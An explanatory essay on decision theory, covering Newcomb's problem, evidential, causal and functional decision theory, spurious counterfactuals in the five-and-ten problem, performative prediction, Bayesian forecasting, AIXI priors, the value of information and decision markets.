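A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined you, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

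| Action | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box.

Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Causal decision theory uses the same p for both actions, because your action can't change what the predictor did earlier. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the theory recommends taking both whatever p is.

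Functional decision theory gives the same two averages as the evidential theory, $990,000 and $11,000, for a different reason. If your decision procedure had a different output, a good predictor of that procedure would have made a different prediction.

This disagreement can arise even if the predictor is not very accurate. If her accuracy is R, the evidential theory favours one box when $1,000,000 × R is greater than $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R). Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that this holds for any R above 0.5005. Philosophers are also split, with 31.4% favouring two boxes and 21.3% favouring one in a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite.

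The agent's knowledge of the predictor also matters. In a story Neal discusses, a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that almost all such students take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then adds no evidence about the box, and taking both is also the right choice under the evidential theory. In a real Newcomb problem, the choice must still be informative about the box's contents after the agent has taken everything else into account.

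### The case for evidential decision theory, and the blackmail objection

Evidential decision theorists can point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. If an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, taking it is evidence about the state, and these theorists see no reason to ignore that evidence.

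Critics reply that the agent is trying to produce good news instead of good results. The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. If someone hands you a kitten, petting it would be pleasant and can't give you the parasite, but it would be evidence that you already have the parasite, so under the evidential theory you shouldn't pet the kitten. The philosopher Ellery Eells answered such cases with the tickle defence. He argued that you can notice your urge to pet the kitten, and once you know about the urge, giving in to it is no further evidence that you have the parasite.

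Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case in which this defence fails. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. She sends a message demanding $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the program will pay. The message explains this rule. Once the program has the message, paying proves there is no scandal and refusing proves there is one. Losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the evidential theory recommends paying.

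But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. A program that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100.2 million on average. A program that would refuse loses only $0.6 million on average, all from scandals. Knowing its own inclinations can't help the program, because the researcher's rule connects the payment to the scandal whatever those inclinations are.

### The case for causal decision theory, and the predictable loss

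Causal theorists reply that the million is either in the box or not, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If people who take one box tend to be richer, they say, that is because the predictor rewards irrational people. Their theory also handles the kitten and blackmail cases easily, since petting doesn't cause the parasite and paying doesn't prevent the scandal.

Neal argues that two-boxing looks clearly right once we describe a predictor that someone could build. It might sort participants into categories, such as educated people with high blood pressure, and predict whatever most people in that category have done before. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating each participant's thoughts. In that case, you could not tell whether you were the real participant or the simulated one, and causal decision theory itself would recommend taking one box. Suppose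 you think there is an even chance that you are the simulation, and you care about what the real participant receives. Taking one box then has a 0.5 chance of causing the predictor to fill the box, which is worth $500,000 on average, and it costs $500 on average.

The main objection is that a causal agent predictably does worse than it could have. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so a causal agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each ends up with 1 instead of 2. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal agent who could bind itself before the Newcomb prediction would commit to taking one box, so by the theory's own standard, its followers should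 stop using it. Some causal decision theorists accept this, and think it can be rational to make such a commitment in advance but still irrational to take one box without one.

Sjölander works out when following the causal theory would make people earn less than following the evidential one. He imagines a policy that makes a whole population follow one of the two theories, and assumes that people's beliefs about the problem are accurate. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor expects people to take both boxes when they follow the causal theory instead of the evidential one. Switching to the causal theory gains $1,000 and loses $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so it pays only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, the policy would not change her predictions, so Δ would be 0 and the causal population would earn $1,000 more per person. If she can detect how people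 decide, for example from their eye movements or brain activity, Δ could be close to 1, in which case the evidential population would earn nearly $1,000,000 more per person.

This explains part of the disagreement. We can't infer from the 99% accuracy rate alone how the predictor would respond if people decided differently, just as we can't infer the effect of heaters from the 30% damage rate alone.

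### The case for functional decision theory, and impossible suppositions

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent following functional decision theory gets the million without choosing actions merely because they would be good news. The predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, but whether the agent has the parasite does not, so the agent takes one box and pets the kitten. It also cooperates with its copy and refuses the blackmail.

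In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. She judges such promises correctly 99% of the time, and being left in the desert costs you the equivalent of $1,000,000. Causal and evidential agents would refuse to pay once they were safe, because paying would then gain them nothing, so the driver usually leaves them behind and they lose about $990,000 on average. A functional agent would pay, and it loses about $11,000 on average, including the losses from the 1% of cases in which the driver wrongly disbelieves it.

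By the same reasoning, a functional agent leaves the $1,000 even when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and it can see the million, because agents who would take the $1,000 rarely find the other box full. Many people find this hard to accept, and most philosophers think you should take both boxes once you can see what they contain.

A more technical objection is that the theory has no general way to compute its forecasts. Logic determines what a fixed procedure outputs for a given input, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Philosophers call this a counterpossible. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so logic alone can't determine what else would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on its procedure, and they describe finding such graphs as perhaps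 the largest open problem for their theory.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives examples of what makes such reasoning difficult. An agent might have to recognise its own procedure in a program written in another language. It might also meet an opponent who copies its action 80% of the time, or one who relies on an imperfect model of it. People can reason about impossible suppositions. For example, mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. But nobody has turned this ability into a satisfactory general method.

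### Agents that know what they will do

The evidential forecast also runs into trouble with no predictor present. The probability of outcome o given action a is

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it won't take a, then both P(o and a) and P(a) are 0, and the forecast is 0/0, which is undefined. For example, an agent that is certain it will take $1 instead of $100 can't evaluate taking the $100. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every available action a positive probability.

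If an action has a small probability, the forecast is defined but can still be badly wrong. Suppose an agent is almost certain that it will take the $1, and that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disrupted its brain. It would then also need a $1,000 hospital check-up. The agent expects to lose $900 given that it takes the $100, so it takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that its beliefs are then accurate, because it takes the $100 only when a ray strikes. A causal agent avoids the mistake, since taking the $100 doesn't cause a cosmic ray to strike.

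### The five-and-ten problem

Logical proof can lead to the same kind of error. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It has its own source code and a description of the situation, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

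It looks as though no such proof could exist. But if the program searches for long enough, it always takes the five. The reason is a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose P is provable.
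2. With enough time, the program finds a proof that favours the five, and takes it.
3. It receives 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the ten. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this itself by working through steps 1 to 4 with the program's source code.
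6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds a proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The program goes wrong by using "if I take the ten, I get 0" as a forecast, although the statement is true only because the program doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. Searching for longer doesn't help, because a longer search allows the program to find the proof.

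People can also have strange thoughts about actions they know they won't take. Someone about to pick up the ten might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." The thought is harmless because it makes the worse option look bad. The program's absurd forecast is about the better option, and it leads the program to take the five, which makes the forecast true.

### Proposed repairs

A simple change is to search for short proofs first and act on what they show about the two bills. This works here because it is easy to prove that taking the ten yields 10. But in a more complicated environment, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that skips the complications. Adding uncertainty about the situation often fails too. If the program assigns 95% probability to being in the five-and-ten problem, the same argument can apply within that 95%.

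An agent can also try each action occasionally at random, a method called epsilon-exploration. This gives it real evidence about the ten, as long as it can't predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant note that an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken as a habit. Suppose a man applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read his character. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, so random thefts would not teach him that a regular willingness to steal would cost him the job.

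Another repair is for the agent to defy any proof that it will take a given action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that is willing to do this. If the agent found a proof that it would take the five, it would take the ten, and the proof would be wrong. A consistent system can't prove something false in this way, so no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't rule out the ten in advance, as the spurious argument requires.

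Soares and Fallenstein describe a fourth method, which searches from the best outcome to the worst. The program first looks for a proof that some action leads to 10, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds none, it looks for a proof that some action leads to 5. If the system could prove that the program won't take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. The program would then find a proof at the first stage. It couldn't take the ruled-out action without contradicting the system, so it would have to take another action that the system proves will lead to the best outcome. The program therefore either gets the best outcome or has no proofs about untaken actions to mislead it.

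The method behind this guarantee requires determining whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always do, and it works only where outcomes are provable, not just probable. It also fails as a way of judging other agents. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low lead to 3, 2 and 1, and an agent always takes Low. The method can prove that this agent doesn't take Medium, and therefore that Medium "leads to" 3. If it checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the best action.

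The program could instead forecast what would happen to two copies of itself, one fixed in advance to take the 5 and the other to take the 10. The second copy would receive more, so the program would take the 10. But if other agents can read the program's code, they may treat a fixed copy differently from an agent that is still deciding, which would make the forecast wrong for the program itself.

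### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also influence events when other people act on them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread widely. The forecast prompts drastic public health measures, which reduce the spread and make the forecast look wrong. Doctors often predict a patient's illness in order to prevent it. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Machine learning researchers call all these cases performative prediction.

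In some situations, no forecast can be accurate. Demski and Garrabrant imagine mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will see the map and deliberately depart from it. A similar problem can arise with probabilities. Suppose the valley's growers light their heaters only if the published probability of damage is at least 0.5, and that the probability of damage is 0.1 if they light them and 0.9 if they don't. Any forecast below 0.5 makes the true probability 0.9, and any other forecast makes it 0.1. If people's response changes smoothly with the forecast, however, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, remains accurate after publication.

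Suppose the growers sell their fruit through a cooperative, and members leave when they expect it to fail. If an adviser publishes a probability of failure q, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8q. The fixed point is where q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives q = 0.5. We can score each forecast by its average squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0:

| Published forecast | True probability of failure | Average squared error |
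|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 matches the true probability, but it has the largest average error of any forecast between 0 and 1 because it leaves the cooperative's future as uncertain as a coin toss. An extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a forecast performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that result from publishing it, and performatively optimal if no other forecast would have a smaller error once published. Here 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are both optimal. An adviser who starts at 0 and keeps correcting the forecast to match the latest failure rate would move to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244, and eventually approach 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable forecasts can converge on the forecast with the greatest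 error.

The adviser can't learn this from past records, which contain only what happened after the forecasts the adviser published. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement". To find the optimal forecast, the adviser has to estimate what would have happened after forecasts that weren't published, just as the grower had to estimate the damage on cold nights without heaters.

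Even an optimal forecast may be a bad one to publish. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same average error, but the cooperative fails 10% of the time after one and 90% of the time after the other. If the adviser's only aim is a small error, the adviser has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes the cooperative more likely to survive. An adviser who cares about the members has to treat publication as an action and compare its consequences, and may have to choose between a forecast that helps them and one that is true.

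An agent can face the same problem with forecasts about itself. Suppose the grower has to get up at three in the morning to light the heaters. A grower who expects to sleep through the alarm may not set it and then sleeps until morning, while one who expects to get up sets it and gets up. Both forecasts come true, so the grower can't choose between them on accuracy. To choose well, the grower has to compare what would happen with and without the alarm set, instead of starting from a prediction about whether they will set it.

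## Building forecasts from accumulated knowledge

The grower's forecast that unheated cold nights always bring damage was based on only three such nights. A forecast from experience should depend on the number of cases as well as the proportion with each outcome.

Bayesian forecasting does this by considering many possible rates at once. Suppose frost came on 3 of the last 20 nights with weather like tonight's, and let θ be the long-run rate of frost on such nights. Before looking at the records, the grower considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. These initial probabilities are called the prior, and a prior that treats all values alike is called uniform.

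Each value of θ then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the records. A rate of θ gives a particular sequence of 3 frosts and 17 frost-free nights a probability of θ³(1 − θ)¹⁷, so a rate of 0.2 predicted the records about 190 times as well as a rate of 0.5. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which expresses what the grower believes about θ after seeing the evidence. The predictive probability of frost tonight is the average of θ under the posterior. With a uniform prior and k frosts in n nights, it is

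P(frost tonight) = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

Three frosts in 20 nights give a forecast of 4/22, or about 0.18. This is below 0.2, so the grower does nothing. If the next two such nights both bring frost, the forecast rises to 6/24 = 0.25, and running the sprinklers becomes the best action. The same formula gives a probability of 4/5 for damage on a fourth unheated cold night.

Another grower, who moved from a milder valley, might start as if they had seen 10 frosts in 100 nights. After the same 22 nights, their forecast is 15/122, or about 0.12, so they still leave the sprinklers off. After 1,000 nights with 300 frosts, the first grower's forecast would be 0.30 and the second's 0.28, so both would run the sprinklers.

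To count frosts on similar nights, the agent must recognise a frost and know which nights are similar. Ring (2021) proposes in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* that this kind of knowledge also consists of forecasts. On this view, knowing that your keys are in your pocket means predicting that you would feel them if you reached in. In his thought experiment, an agent with a few simple sensors builds twelve layers of such predictions, from raw pixels and touch to something like walls, rooms and floor plans. The thought experiment supports the claim that an agent could build some abstract knowledge this way, but not his broader suggestion that all knowledge works like this.

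### When a forecaster is sure to learn

The grower considered only fixed rates of frost. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, covers every pattern a computer program can produce. Like AIXI, it uses a prior in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

Suppose a program 30 bits long generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and a forecaster always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each time the forecaster is wrong, it discards the programs that made the wrong prediction, which held at least half of the remaining weight. After 31 errors, less weight would remain than the true program had at the start. But the true program is never wrong and keeps its weight, so the forecaster can make at most 30 errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the programming language changes such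 a bound only by a constant.

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 covers forecasts that are probabilities. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea that forecasters come to agree as they share more evidence back to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and considers the 1962 theorem the first general result of this kind. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) measures the disagreement between two forecasters, P and Q, by their total variation distance,

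d(P, Q) = sup |P(D) − Q(D)|,

which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event D. Suppose that P gives probability 0 to every event to which Q gives probability 0. This condition is called absolute continuity. The theorem states that, with probability 1 according to P, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future shrinks to 0 as they make the same observations. The two growers meet the condition, because neither prior rules out any range of frost rates.

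If P is the true distribution and is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the theorem guarantees that Q's forecasts will converge to P's. Absolute continuity always holds if Q gives P some positive weight, because any event with positive probability under P then has positive probability under Q. It fails if frost comes exactly every fifth night and a grower considers only fixed rates of frost. The grower then gives that endless pattern a probability of 0 and will forecast about 0.2 every night, although the right forecast is always 0 or 1. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge in this sense.

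For some forecasts, the prior only has to give weight to rates near the true one. If the true rate is fixed at exactly 0.3, a uniform prior gives that single value no weight, so the theorem doesn't apply. The grower's forecasts for the next night still approach 0.3, because the prior gives weight to every range around 0.3. Only forecasts about the infinite future, such as whether the long-run rate will be exactly 0.3, remain wrong.

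*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem's guarantee uses one forecaster's probabilities, so on a Bayesian reading it means only that this forecaster believes the forecasts will converge. The paper's own version instead gives a sceptic a strategy for betting against both forecasters. If their forecasts don't converge, the sceptic wins enough to discredit at least one of them.

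### When the world is too large to model

Demski and Garrabrant use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the prior gives the truth some weight. An agent that is part of the world can't count on this, since a complete model of the world would have to contain a complete model of the agent. Other agents make the problem worse. If two programs playing rock-paper-scissors each try to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes.

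Without realizability, a Bayesian forecaster still has one guarantee about its total loss, which is the sum of log₂(1/q) over all observations, where q is the probability it gave to what happened. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/8, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log₂ 8 = 3, however many nights it observes. Over a long period, the forecaster therefore predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on the list, even if every hypothesis is false.

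Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong for an agent. The posterior may keep changing forever, stated probabilities may not match observed frequencies, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may all be wrong. To illustrate the first two failures, suppose the grower thinks the frost rate is either 0.2 or 0.8, starts with even odds, and the true rate is 0.5. Each frost multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each frost-free night divides them by four. After three more frosts than frost-free nights, the odds are 64 to 1 and the forecast is 0.79. After three fewer, it is 0.21. Chance will keep moving the forecast between these levels, but frost will occur half the time after either forecast.

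An agent can also have a true hypothesis but be unable to work out what it predicts. The grower might know the laws of physics and tonight's weather conditions but still be unable to calculate the temperature at dawn. Bayesian learning weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, so it can't weigh a hypothesis whose predictions nobody can calculate.

### The value of information

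When a forecast is uncertain, the agent can act on it or look for more evidence. If the probability of frost is 0.1, the grower's best action is to do nothing, which gives an average utility of 90. With a perfect forecast, like the one from the midnight thermometer, the grower would light the heaters only before a frost, and the average would rise to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96. The forecast is therefore worth 6. In general, the value of information is the expected utility of choosing after receiving it, minus the expected utility of choosing now.

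A perfect forecast is worth the most, 16, at a frost probability of 0.6, where the sprinklers and the heaters are equally good choices. Its value falls to 0 as frost becomes either impossible or certain, because the grower then already knows what to do.

Information can be valuable without being perfect. Suppose an alarm sounds before 80% of frosts and also on 10% of frost-free nights. At a frost probability of 0.1, it sounds on 17% of nights, and frost follows on nearly half of those. The table shows how much each action contributes to the average in each case:

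| Action | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9.0 | **81.0** | 90.0 |
| Run sprinklers | **11.3** | 73.7 | 85.0 |
| Light heaters | 10.2 | 49.8 | 60.0 |

Without the alarm, the grower has to choose one row, and the best total is 90. With it, the grower can choose the best entry in each column, running the sprinklers if the alarm sounds and doing nothing otherwise. The average is then 11.3 + 81 = 92.3, so the alarm is worth 2.3.

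A worse alarm, which sounds before half of all frosts and on a quarter of frost-free nights, would be worth nothing. When it sounded, the probability of frost would rise only to 0.18, and the grower would still do nothing.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower the expected utility of an agent's choice. The table contains the main idea of the proof. If f(j, k) is the entry for action j and result k, then

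Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side adds up the best entry in each column, while the right side is the best row total. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could pick the same row in every column. The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the evidence shows.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle behind the theorem. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that an agent who uses more evidence expects to choose better. Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Hosiasson published related arguments in 1931, and Savage included a version in his 1954 book.

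The theorem assumes that observing doesn't change anything relevant. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to learn correctly from the evidence and then choose the best action. An agent who expects to conclude the opposite of what the evidence supports has a reason not to look at it.

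Other people's reactions can make free evidence harmful too. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit this point to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. For example, an insurer might sell frost insurance to a grower who hasn't read the thermometer but refuse to sell it to one who has.

Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem offers you a free look inside the opaque box, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. An evidential agent knows that after looking it would take both boxes, whatever it saw. It expects to get far less money that way than by declining to look and taking only the opaque box, so it would pay to avoid the information.

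*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can also fail when forecasts are ranges of probabilities. Suppose you can take a sure $40 or a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and you rank options by the lowest average payoff your forecast allows. The bet averages $50, so you take it. But suppose you first learn whether the coin "matches" a ball drawn from an urn with between 30% and 70% black balls, where heads matches black and tails matches red. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the ball is black, and if they don't, it becomes the probability that the ball is red. Either could be anything from 30% to 70%, so the bet's lowest average falls to $30 and you take the $40 whatever you learn. You would therefore prefer not to find out whether they match. An agent who could commit to the bet in advance would avoid this problem, so the result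 depends partly on how we think agents should plan a series of choices.

### Forecasts that experience never tests

An agent observes the consequences of only the actions it takes. Suppose frost is certain and lighting the heaters yields 60. The grower could instead use a cloth cover, which costs 5 to put up and saves the whole crop with an unknown probability s. If the grower has never used the cover and starts with a uniform prior, the forecast for s is 0.5. The cover's expected yield is then 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, which is less than 60, so the grower lights the heaters.

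If s is really 0.9, the cover would average 85. But a grower who always lights the heaters never finds this out, and the forecast stays at 0.5. A grower who expected 0.9 when the truth was 0.5 would use the cover, see it fail and lower the forecast. Experience therefore tends to correct a forecast that is too optimistic about an action, but it may never correct one that is too pessimistic.

Exploration means taking an action partly to learn about it. Trying the cover once loses the grower 15 on average, so a grower who looks only one night ahead would never try it. If the cover works, which happens half the time, the forecast rises to 2/3 and the cover's average rises to 61.7. The grower then switches to the cover and gains 1.7 on each later frosty night, or 0.83 when averaged over both results of the trial. The trial is therefore worthwhile if more than 18 frosty nights remain, and the threshold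 is lower if the grower keeps learning from each night.

Thompson sampling lets an agent explore without calculating how much each trial is worth. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Here the grower would draw a value for s and use the cover if that value was above 0.65, which has a 35% chance of happening on the first night. Demski and Garrabrant report that a version of AIXI using this method is optimal in the long run in any environment that a program with access to coin flips could generate.

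### Priors that prevent exploration

Ordinary AIXI counts the value of what it might learn, but this doesn't ensure that it explores enough. Leike and Hutter prove that certain priors, which they call dogmatic, can keep it following almost any policy.

The choice of prior can determine which policy AIXI follows. For any computable policy, we can add a hypothesis to AIXI's usual prior that agrees with it as long as the agent follows the policy, but predicts a reward of 0 forever after any departure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this hypothesis has 100 times the weight of the usual prior, the agent expects about a 99% chance of getting nothing after a departure, so departing is worth at most 0.0099. The agent will therefore follow the policy if the usual prior predicts an average reward above 0.01 from doing so.

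As long as the agent follows its policy, the threatening hypothesis and the usual prior make the same predictions about everything it sees, so their weights stay at 100 to 1. The agent learns to predict the results of this policy correctly, but it could still choose the same poor slot machine every time, or correctly predict only a third of the digits in a sequence when random guessing would get half of them right.

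Other priors cause different failures. Under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, an agent with a finite lifetime expects the same rewards whatever it does, so it values every action equally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

These priors come from programming languages that Leike and Hutter designed to cause problems. They call such languages unnatural, though nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In pure prediction, a bad choice of language adds only a limited number of errors, because the forecaster's beliefs don't affect what evidence it receives. But an agent that acts can avoid the evidence that would correct its beliefs. This problem disappears in sequence prediction if the agent cares only about the next reward, since it then ignores the later consequences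 of its actions. Leike and Hutter also cite a proof that Bayesian agents learn to act optimally in a class of environments where every situation can be reached from every other, if the agents look further and further ahead over time.

We can make AIXI explore more, but exploration can be dangerous where some mistakes are permanent. The BayesExp method guarantees that the agent's average performance approaches the best available from the situations it reaches. To achieve this, the agent sometimes takes actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful. The agent can also fall into a trap with very low rewards and still meet the guarantee, because no other action there would do better.

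### When the forecaster does not choose

Missing feedback also causes problems when one person makes the forecasts and another makes the choice. A grower can pay an adviser using a scoring rule, which calculates the payment from the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if advisers expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe, as with a fixed fee minus the squared error. In some prediction markets, traders take turns revising a forecast, and each is paid the amount by which their revision improves its score.

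A decision market uses such forecasts to choose an action. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) traces the term to the economist Robin Hanson. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the simplest rule, taking the action with the highest predicted chance of success, and notes that it may fail to reward honest forecasts whatever scoring rule the market uses. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that this is because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked.

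Suppose a market predicts that the crop will survive with probability 0.8 under the heaters and 0.3 under the cover. A trader knows that the first figure is right and that the second should be 0.6. If she reports both honestly, the grower lights the heaters and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for the action taken. If she instead reports 0.5 for the heaters and 0.6 for the cover, the grower uses the cover, and the crop's chance of survival falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Her expected gain is (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and nobody can show that her forecast for the heaters was false.

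One remedy is for the grower to choose partly at random. If the grower takes the market's favourite with probability 0.95 and the other action with probability 0.05, and divides each payment by the probability of the action taken, the trader expects to gain by improving either forecast and to lose by misreporting one. But, as with exploration, the grower must sometimes take the worse action. Doing so 5% of the time lowers the average chance of saving the crop from 0.8 to 0.79.

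In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision maker uses private information about an action's likely result to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. This allows the decision maker to avoid choosing actions at random.

A decision maker can also ask an expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every action. Chen et al. (2014) note that the expert must then earn the most by recommending the action the decision maker would prefer. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study payments that reward both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast for the recommended action. They propose giving or selling the expert shares in the project. An expert with a 1% share of a crop's final value would earn the most by recommending the action that best protects the crop. Shares may not be enough if the expert also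 sells heaters. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* develops scoring rules for experts with their own interest in the decision.

### When conditions change

Accumulated experience can mislead an agent when the world changes. Suppose the grower has recorded 100 frosts in 1,000 nights, and the frost rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If the grower counts every night equally, the forecast is only about 0.13 after 100 nights at the new rate. It takes about 500 nights to pass 0.2, and until then the grower leaves the sprinklers off when running them would be better.

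More data can make the grower more confident in a rate that was never right. After 1,000 nights at each rate, the posterior is concentrated near 0.25 and puts almost no probability on 0.4, although 0.4 has been the true rate for the last 1,000 nights. Realizability fails here because the grower considered only hypotheses in which the rate never changes.

If the grower counted only the last 50 nights, the forecast would reach about 0.4 within 50 nights of the change. But discarding old data also makes forecasts less reliable when conditions are stable. With a ten-night window and a steady frost rate of 0.1, two frosts are enough to push the forecast above 0.2, and this happens about a quarter of the time. A Bayesian grower could instead include hypotheses in which the rate occasionally changes, so that recent nights would count for more when they differed sharply from older ones. The grower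 would still need a reasonable idea of how often changes happen.

When only some conditions change, a forecaster can reuse the figures that still hold. In the valley's record, 30% of nights were cold, and damage still occurred on a third of cold nights with heating. If cold nights become twice as common but the heaters work as before, the grower only has to replace the 30% with 60%. The forecast probability of damage with heating every night then rises from 0.1 to 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. A grower who had recorded only the overall damage rate would have to start counting again.

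Change also gives the agent a reason to retry actions it has rejected. A grower who tested the cloth cover ten years ago and saw it fail may have been right to return to the heaters. But if manufacturers have since improved the cloth, the old forecast is too pessimistic, and the grower can't discover this from their own records without trying the cover again.

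## How forecast errors turn into worse decisions

A wrong forecast makes a decision worse only if it changes which action the agent takes. Suppose the grower forecasts a frost probability of 0.1 when the true probability is 0.3. The grower does nothing and gets 70 on average, instead of the 75 that running the sprinklers would yield. If the grower forecasts 0.3 when the true probability is 0.5, the error is just as large but does no harm, because running the sprinklers is the best action at both probabilities.

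### The most that one choice can lose

Suppose the agent's estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most e. The action with the highest estimate is then worth at most 2e less than the best action. To see why, let a be the action the agent takes and b the best one, and write V for true values and V̂ for estimates:

V(a) ≥ V̂(a) − e ≥ V̂(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the agent gave action a the highest estimate. So if the best action is better than every other action by more than 2e, the agent is certain to take it.

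If the estimated value of each action is off by at most e, choosing the action that looks best can lose as much as 2e. Suppose the sprinklers are worth 70 and the heaters 60, but the grower underestimates the sprinklers by 5 and overestimates the heaters by 5. Both then seem to be worth 65, so the grower may light the heaters and lose 10. An agent is more likely to choose an action whose value it has overestimated, but the 2e limit already allows for this bias.

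The bound is often much higher than the actual loss, because a single wrong forecast tends to shift the estimated values of several actions in the same direction. Forecasting 0.1 instead of 0.3 makes the grower overestimate the value of doing nothing by 20 and of using the sprinklers by 10, so e is 20 and the bound is 40, but the loss is only 5. The choice between two actions depends on the difference between their values, which the grower gets wrong by only 10.

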